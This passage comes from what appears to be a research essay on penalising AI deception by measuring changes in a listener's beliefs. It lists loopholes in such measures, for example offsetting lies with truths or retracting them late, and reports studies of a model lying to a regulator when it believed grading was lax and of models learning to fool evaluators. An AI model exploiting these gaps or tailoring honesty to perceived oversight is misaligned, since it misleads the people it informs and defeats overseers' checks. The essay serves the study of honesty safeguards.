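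Now add a credulous receiver, who takes the report at face value. Suppose the true value has a variance of 1, the sender knows it exactly, and x has a mean of zero and a variance of 0.25. Bertomeu and Cheynel's formulas then give these results:

| Lying cost c | Deception cost e | Average exaggeration | Rational receiver's mean squared error | Credulous receiver's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
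| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.022 | 0.08 |

The deception cost almost eliminates the rational receiver's error but slightly increases the credulous one's. Adding a higher lying cost protects the credulous receiver, because it applies to the words rather than to a forecast of their effect. It also makes the report less precise for the rational receiver, though still much better than with no deception cost. Combining a belief measure with a check on literal truth is therefore a useful safeguard when the planner doesn't know who is listening.

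Another safeguard is to require the plan to meet the limit under each of several observer models. Ornik and Topcu, who also plan for the worst case, note that the best policy is generally easier to compute if the observer's update rule may change over time than if it is fixed but unknown. The easier version is also more cautious, since it guards against sequences of reactions that no single fixed rule would produce.

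With the prior as the baseline, this caution can rule out telling the truth. The trusting observer at the cups expects the performer to name the right cup nine times in ten, and the suspicious observer expects it one time in ten. The ball is under cup 2, and the table gives the rise in log loss from each baseline.

| What the performer does | Trusting, from the prior | Suspicious, from the prior | Trusting, from the honest answer | Suspicious, from the honest answer |
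|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "cup 2" | −0.993 | 1.204 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays silent | 0 | 0 | 0.993 | −1.204 |
| Says "cup 1" | 1.897 | −0.300 | 2.890 | −1.504 |

The performer can only stay silent if neither observer's log loss may rise above its level under the prior, and can only tell the truth if the limit is instead the loss an honest answer would have produced. With the honest answer as the baseline, a planner that follows the truthful policy scores zero under every observer model, because it induces the same belief that the policy would have produced. Adding more models therefore never rules that policy out. The drawback of this baseline is that the planner may tell a suspicious listener a truth that it expects to mislead them, when silence would have done less harm.

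Several models still protect only against observers who resemble one of them.

### Combining the repairs

The repairs work best in combination. The first column below shows a limit on the running total of log loss on each question, starting from the prior. Each later column adds one change. "Serious rivals" are false answers that end with a probability of at least 5%.

| Weakness | Running log-loss total for each question | Plus log-odds limits for serious rivals | Plus a fixed truthful policy as the baseline | Plus several observer models |
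|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsetting lies with truths | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Talking longer | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Splitting a shift into small steps | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Correcting the belief too late | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Concentrating false probability | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Telling the truth, then taking it back | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
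| Leaving false priors alone | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Choosing a vague truthful policy | Does not arise | Does not arise | Partly closed | Partly closed |
| Relying on the wrong observer model | Open | Open | Open | Partly closed |

A gap marked "Closed" is closed only if the relevant question is on the list and the forecasts are right. The third column closes the gap for false priors only if the policy requires the agent to correct them, and it adds the risk that the policy is vague.

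Some influence does not show up in any of these measures. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* compares messages built on Bayesian persuasion, which work by changing the listener's belief, with other persuasive messages. Listeners accepted the proposal about as often with both kinds, but the other messages moved their stated belief by only about 0.04. The researchers attribute part of the effect to framing. A planner under a strict belief limit would have a reason to prefer these other messages. They need not be deceptive, but someone who adopted the limit to protect people's choices would want to know about them.

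### What training has shown so far

The calculations above show that these loopholes exist, but not that trained models use them. For example, the seller that Abdulhai and colleagues trained against belief misalignment could have lowered its score by offsetting one lie with several truths, or by correcting its lies in its last message. Their method already estimates the buyer's belief about every feature after every turn, so publishing the error for each feature at each turn would make it easy to check whether the seller did either.

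KnownLieBench trained models on its own benchmark scores. Training toward honesty made models lie less often when they had an incentive to lie. Training on graded deception didn't significantly change how often they lied under that incentive, but it made lies more successful in the control conversations, which had no such incentive. Counting lies alone would have missed this. The result supports measuring effects on the listener, although it doesn't show how a model behaves when it is penalized for those effects.

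*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late checkpoint from the reinforcement learning of a model in OpenAI's o3 line, after changing what each believed about how it would be graded. In one task, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Beliefs about the grader strongly affected the late checkpoint's willingness to lie but only slightly affected the early one's. The same pattern appeared in a coding task that tested whether models broke their promises. A model like the late checkpoint might stay within a belief limit only when it thinks someone is applying one, and no choice of formula can solve that problem.

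A planner may also exploit the grader's errors. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites earlier work showing that feedback from an evaluator who cannot fully check a claim can teach a model to mislead. With a belief penalty, the evaluator must also judge what the listener believes, and in dialogue research a language model often makes this judgment. Smith and colleagues warn that language models' beliefs are less stable than people's and depend far more on context. A planner might therefore learn wording that lowers the simulated listener's error without informing a person. One test would be to have people talk with the trained model, ask them what they believe after each turn, and compare their answers with the simulated listener's.
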